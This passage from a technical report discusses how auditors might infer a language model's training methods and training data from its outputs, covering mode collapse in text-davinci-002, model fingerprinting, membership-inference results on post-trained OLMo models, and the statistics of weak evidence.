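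Other habits came from more than one training stage. After DPO, the model wrote more fan fiction with questionable content, as expected from the preference data. The team filtered the relevant pairs out of the DPO data and trained again, but the habit still grew somewhat. They found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. They think SFT had already taught the model to write such stories, and that related examples in the remaining DPO data were enough to strengthen the habit.

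## Whether outputs can show which training a model received

Recovering a reward from a model's outputs only makes sense if the developer trained the model with one. An outside auditor may not know whether that happened, because many companies publish little about how they train their models. The auditor first has to work out which kinds of training the model received, often from its answers alone.

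### Five audit questions

An audit of a model's training can ask at least five different things, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | What the auditor needs | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer post-train the model at all? | Text, plus known base and post-trained models for comparison | Often well for ordinary assistants |
| Which method did the developer use? | Parameters or token probabilities from before and after the stage | Partly with parameters, apparently untested with text alone |
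| Whose outputs did the model learn from? | Texts from candidate teachers, plus token probabilities from the model and an earlier version | Well if the true teacher is among the candidates |
| What did the training reward? | Many samples or token probabilities from before and after the stage | Relative rewards only, under strong assumptions |
| Which examples did the training include? | Token probabilities, the suspected examples and similar examples that the training left out | Partly for SFT, hardly at all for DPO or reinforcement learning |

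Researchers call access "black-box" when they can see only a model's output text, and "grey-box" when they can also see token probabilities but not parameters. Repeated sampling can partly make up for missing token probabilities. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), for example, describes a way to use a model's continuations to estimate the probability it assigns to a text.

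A model's outputs can show signs of a training method that its developer didn't use. Suppose a developer uses SFT to copy the answers of an assistant that another company trained with RLHF. The copy may pick up the assistant's vocabulary and frequent use of lists. An auditor could correctly identify the original assistant, and even work out what its reward favoured, but would be wrong to conclude that the copy's developer used RLHF.

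### When a habit points to a method

People who infer a training method from a model's text usually reason by analogy. Models trained with RLHF give narrow answers and this model gives narrow answers, so its developer probably used RLHF. The inference works only under four conditions:

- The training in question produces the habit.
- Models without that training rarely have the habit.
- The habit persists when the prompt or sampling settings change, and after further training.
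- The auditor has a suitable model for comparison.

The best way to find out whether a training stage produced a habit is to compare checkpoints from before and after it. Olmo 3 already used "wait" frequently before post-training, so post-training did not produce that habit. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared the answers of 105 models to 96 prompts, had more mixed results. Among roughly six popular answers to each prompt, the base models already ranked the overall favourite first for 56% to 68% of the prompts, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT didn't increase how often the favourite came first, but it raised the favourite's share of the probability from 44% to 58%.

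Another favourite, "serendipity", appeared only with SFT. The OLMo 3.1 base model never gave it in 199 valid answers when asked to "pick a word", but the SFT version did. Post-training can therefore strengthen an old preference or add a new one, and the finished model's answers don't show which happened.

### A ruler made from OLMo 2

The random-choice experiments by Jang and colleagues offer a simple way to try out an audit. In OLMo 2, the average distance from the target probabilities rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. An auditor might treat these four scores as marks on a ruler and assign any other model to the nearest one:

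| Model | Known training | Score | Nearest OLMo 2 stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Pretraining | 0.19 | Base |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base | Pretraining | 0.20 | Base |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | Pretraining | 0.20 | Base |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Includes preference training | 0.34 | SFT |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 Instruct | SFT, according to its developer | 0.45 | RLVR |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Several stages, including DPO | 0.54 | RLVR, but beyond the end of the ruler |

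The ruler separates base models from post-trained ones every time, but it misidentifies the training method for both Llama and Mistral. An auditor would conclude that Mistral was trained with reinforcement learning and that Llama never had preference training, which is close to the reverse of the truth. A second run with a different seed gave 0.33 for Llama and the same 0.45 and 0.54 for the other two, so random variation doesn't explain the errors.

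The score alone cannot show which training a model received, because it also depends on the base model, the training data and how far training moved the parameters. In the experiment that scaled OLMo 2's SFT update, enlarging the update by a quarter gave almost exactly the DPO score without any preference training. Halving it gave a score closer to the base model's than to the finished SFT model's. Judged by this score, a model could therefore be mistaken for a base model after light SFT or for a DPO model after heavy SFT.

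A measure calibrated on models of one size may also be wrong for models of another. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on maths problems with different methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT reached 54.4% accuracy and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, reached 38.7%. At 7 billion, SimPO did better, with 85.8% to SFT's 76.4%. The larger runs trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, but this made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters.

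Li measured accuracy rather than the statistics of the text, so the experiment is only a warning that the ranking of methods can change with model size. Li also tested 19 alternatives to standard DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and only SimPO's accuracy differed significantly. This suggests a limit to how specific an audit could be, since an auditor would need some other measurement to tell the rest apart.

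### The text-davinci-002 mistake

Experienced users of language models made much the same error. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described the strangely uniform outputs of text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI. When asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often giving individual tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97. OpenAI's original base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly across the numbers, with a slight preference for 42.

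janus blamed RLHF in the post's original title, but then heard from several credible sources that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 that way. RLHF was a sensible guess because training on rewards favours settling on one answer more than next-token prediction does. OpenAI had said only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. A later post from Conjecture, which also published janus's post, describes the method as fine-tuning on highly rated samples (*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*).

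Fine-tuning on highly rated samples uses the ordinary SFT loss, but people's ratings determine the training examples. An auditor could therefore correctly conclude that human preferences had shaped text-davinci-002 but misidentify the method. The comparison with davinci was also flawed because, as commenters on the later post pointed out, text-davinci-002 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002.

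The mistake went uncorrected for months even though janus discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people. In the correction, janus suggests that the lack of objections had seemed like confirmation. Many of those people probably knew no more about the training than janus did, so their agreement added little evidence.

The later post compared code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model didn't show the same bias toward 97. Across two of the original prompts and two new ones, the base model's outputs weren't consistently the most varied. According to the post, RLHF's KL penalty should limit the loss of entropy, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty.

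The test used only four prompts, too few to establish how RLHF affects a model in general, and two of them imitated a computer session in which a program prints a random number. It also measured only next-token entropy, calculated from an incomplete list of probabilities. One commenter pointed out that a model could vary the wording of each sentence and still end every story with a wedding party. The same commenter had found text-davinci-003 much more rigid than text-davinci-002 when writing poetry. The test is fair evidence that narrow answers aren't specific to RLHF, but it doesn't show that RLHF preserves variety.

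### Prompts, settings and later training

A signature is useful to an auditor only if it doesn't disappear when someone rewrites the prompt. Text-davinci-002's preference for particular numbers depended on the prompt. When janus had the model imitate a Python interpreter, it chose numbers more evenly than davinci did with the same prompt. This effect was much weaker when the same code appeared inside a chat.

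Jang and colleagues measured this sensitivity in their simulated survey with GPT-4o. They varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the simulated person's description between calls. These changes added 0.6 bits of entropy to the answers, about a quarter of the maximum for five options. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words of the prompt had almost no effect, and raising the temperature to 1.5 added just 0.1 bits. An auditor who always uses the same wording might therefore measure a much stronger collapse than one who varies it.

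The way a company serves a model can affect its answers as much as the prompt does. In *The One-Word Census*, answers from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had an average entropy of 1.90 bits through a commercial service and 3.57 bits when the researchers ran the same final checkpoint on their own hardware, with its parameters compressed to 8 bits each. Those entropies are equivalent to about four and twelve equally likely answers. The two versions had the same favourite answer for only 58 of the 96 prompts. The compression, the service's settings or hidden instructions could explain the difference, but training can't, because the checkpoint was the same.

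Later training can also erase a habit. OLMo 3.1 began using the word "serendipity" after SFT, but DPO reduced it to 7% of answers and reinforcement learning to 2%. An auditor who relied on this word to recognise SFT would probably miss the SFT stage in the finished model.

### Finding something to compare with

Auditors need the right base model to work out what post-training changed, but a developer may not name it. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to recognise descendants of a known model. The method searches for strings of unlikely, mostly meaningless tokens that reliably produce a particular response from the original model. Fine-tuning data almost never contain such strings, so a descendant tends to keep the response. In four model families, these fingerprints persisted through fine-tuning, compression, and changes to the prompt template and sampling settings.

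Finding the fingerprints requires the original model's parameters, but anyone can then test a suspect model by sending it the strings. The mathematical argument for why the responses persist covers only a single training step, so the experiments are the stronger evidence. The fingerprints work because post-training doesn't change these responses, so they identify a model's ancestor but provide almost no information about what happened to the model afterwards.

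*TokenPrint* (2026) compares models more broadly, running each one 250 times and calibrating the similarities against pairs of models with a documented relationship. It presents the results as hypotheses for further investigation, which is sensible because the measure can't establish a cause.

Even confirming a model's ancestor may not be enough to identify its training method, because separating the effects of the training stages also requires the checkpoints between them, which developers of commercial models rarely release.

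### Better evidence about the method

No one appears to have published a test of whether a classifier can tell from text alone if an unfamiliar model has been through SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. Existing classifiers identify particular models or teachers. The most promising evidence about training methods comes from the model's internals.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the parameters unchanged, while the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero left 86% unchanged. Someone with both checkpoints could therefore reasonably guess whether the developer used SFT or reinforcement learning in between.

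The same evidence is less useful for distinguishing reinforcement learning from preference training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several methods, including GRPO and two relatives of DPO, typically left at least 70% of the parameters unchanged.

The difference could also come partly from the size of the training steps. A computer stores each parameter with limited precision, so a very small update can round to no change. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate for SFT that was 80 times as high as the one for DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT with unusually small steps might leave a pattern that looks like that of reinforcement learning. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how related properties of the updates vary with the learning rate, which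 is the kind of control an auditor would need.

SFT comes before reinforcement learning and changes most of the parameters. If the developer releases only the base model and the finished one, a sparse reinforcement learning update would therefore be hard to notice.

Token probabilities may be an alternative. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) compared SFT on long worked solutions with reinforcement learning in models that answer questions about images. SFT shifted the model's token probabilities noticeably, especially at the beginnings of sentences, while reinforcement learning left them close to the original. But an auditor would still need the original model to measure this shift, and SFT on short answers in the model's own style might produce a much smaller one.

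### Detecting individual training examples

Some audits look for particular training data rather than a training method. A publisher may want to know whether a developer trained on its material, and a researcher may suspect that a model was trained on a benchmark's answers. Zhang's team built WildTrace to measure how well auditors can detect such data after post-training on a realistic scale.

Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 DPO preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts. For each stage, they held back 250 examples in each of four areas: maths, programming, instruction following and general questions. They then tested whether thirteen detection methods could distinguish these from 250 similar examples used in training.

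The best single method was Min-K%++, which scores a text by its least expected tokens, after allowing for how uncertain the model was at each point. A text from the training data should contain fewer surprises. Across all stages, the method's average AUROC was only 0.558, where 0.5 is chance. A related method, Min-K%, did better when the researchers subtracted the score from the checkpoint before the stage, with an average of 0.604. Averaging over the four areas within each stage shows where the success comes from:

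| Stage that used the examples | AUROC, Min-K%++ | AUROC, Min-K% with earlier checkpoint | Training examples caught by Min-K%++ at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.655 | 0.796 | 24.5% |
| DPO | 0.516 | 0.519 | 6.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.502 | 0.496 | 6.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detection remains limited at this scale. It barely works for DPO and reinforcement learning, but an AUROC of 0.796 for SFT is a substantial signal. The difference makes sense because only SFT directly raises the probability of the example answer, and a reinforcement learning dataset may contain no answer to memorise.

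Text-only detection did much worse. None of the six methods that score the model's own answers had an average AUROC above 0.500, and some of those also use token probabilities. One of the six comes from *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), which proposes that a model's solutions to a problem become more alike if the problem was in its training data. In Zhang's test, this method's AUROC for reinforcement learning examples averaged 0.47. However, the test limited sequences to 2,048 tokens, and the model could write up to 8,192 during training, so the test may have missed similarities later in the solutions.

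Detection looks far easier in small experiments. A method based on token entropy had an AUROC of 0.927 when the model was trained on 20,000 examples, but only 0.517 with a million. The small-scale signal seems to survive later training. After a model trained on 10,000 SFT examples went through DPO and reinforcement learning, Min-K%++'s AUROC for the SFT examples fell only from 0.857 to 0.844.

The choice of comparison examples matters as much as the method. Zhang's team compared maths problems with general questions when the model had trained on neither set, and a method based on predictability still separated them with an AUROC of 0.949 because they differed in subject. An auditor who compared a publisher's archive with unrelated web pages could likewise mistake a difference in subject for overwhelming evidence of copying.

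The choice of reference model mattered less. On a model trained with a million SFT examples, detection had an average AUROC of 0.62 with no reference, 0.70 with the true base model, and 0.74 with a small Llama model from another company. An auditor looking for SFT examples may therefore not need the exact base model, unlike one trying to isolate the effect of a training stage.

Audits of reinforcement learning data need more than a model's output text. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) assumes that the auditor has the released model's token probabilities, the base model or a close equivalent, and a way to check answers. It also assumes that the auditor already knows the developer used RLVR, so the method can't show whether a model received that training.

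### How strong the evidence must be

A test that detects most violations can still produce mostly false accusations if violations are rare. The test in *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) is a good example because it is fairly strong. A document owner plants preference data that reward an unusual style whenever the owner's documents appear. A model that picks up the style has probably trained on the data. The paper reports that the test detects 67% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of cases without a violation.

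Suppose investigators check 1,000 suspected violations, of which 100 are real. The test flags 67 of the real violations and 90 of the other 900 cases, so only 67 of the 157 flagged cases (43%) are real violations.

The general rule is that the odds of guilt after a positive test equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. This ratio is known as the likelihood ratio. The table applies the rule to single positive results, again assuming that 10% of suspicions are correct:

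| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a positive is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted preference data | 67% | 10% | 6.7 | 43% |
| SFT example in WildTrace | 24.5% | 5% | 4.9 | 35% |
| DPO or reinforcement learning example in WildTrace | 6% | 5% | 1.2 | 12% |

A positive result would need a likelihood ratio of 171 to be 95% reliable, and still 19 if investigators initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely.

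Testing many examples can make up for a weak test. If a developer used all of a 200-example collection for SFT, the WildTrace rates imply about 49 positives, compared with 10 if it used none. Chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) takes a related approach using only text, comparing a suspect model's responses with those of reference models. But more examples reduce only random errors. If the collection differs from the comparison texts in subject or style, a larger sample makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

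Claims about training methods are even harder to support, because each model counts as only one case. If a signature appeared in every model trained with RLHF and in none of seven unrelated models trained without it, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 35% at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers would need about 510 unrelated control models with no false alarms to support a likelihood ratio of 171, and 56 to support a ratio of 19. Few model families have public records detailed enough for them to serve as controls, and several checkpoints from one family don't count as independent cases.

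Weak signatures can still be useful. A likelihood ratio of 5 can justify asking a developer for its training records, which could settle the question directly, but it doesn't justify accusing the developer publicly.

### Deliberate removal

The calculations so far assume that developers don't try to hide their training. A developer who knows which habit an auditor measures can often reduce it with instructions, editing or further training. They may also do this simply because users dislike the habit. The absence of a habit is therefore weaker evidence about a model's training than its presence.

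Removal becomes harder when the developer doesn't know what the auditor will test. Tsai and colleagues propose that a model's owner keep the fingerprint prompts secret but publish a cryptographic hash of each one before release. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from the prompt but that is practically impossible to reverse. In a dispute, the owner reveals a prompt, and others can check that it matches the published hash and test the suspect model themselves. Publishing the hash in advance also stops the owner from searching the suspect model's answers for a coincidence and presenting it as a fingerprint.
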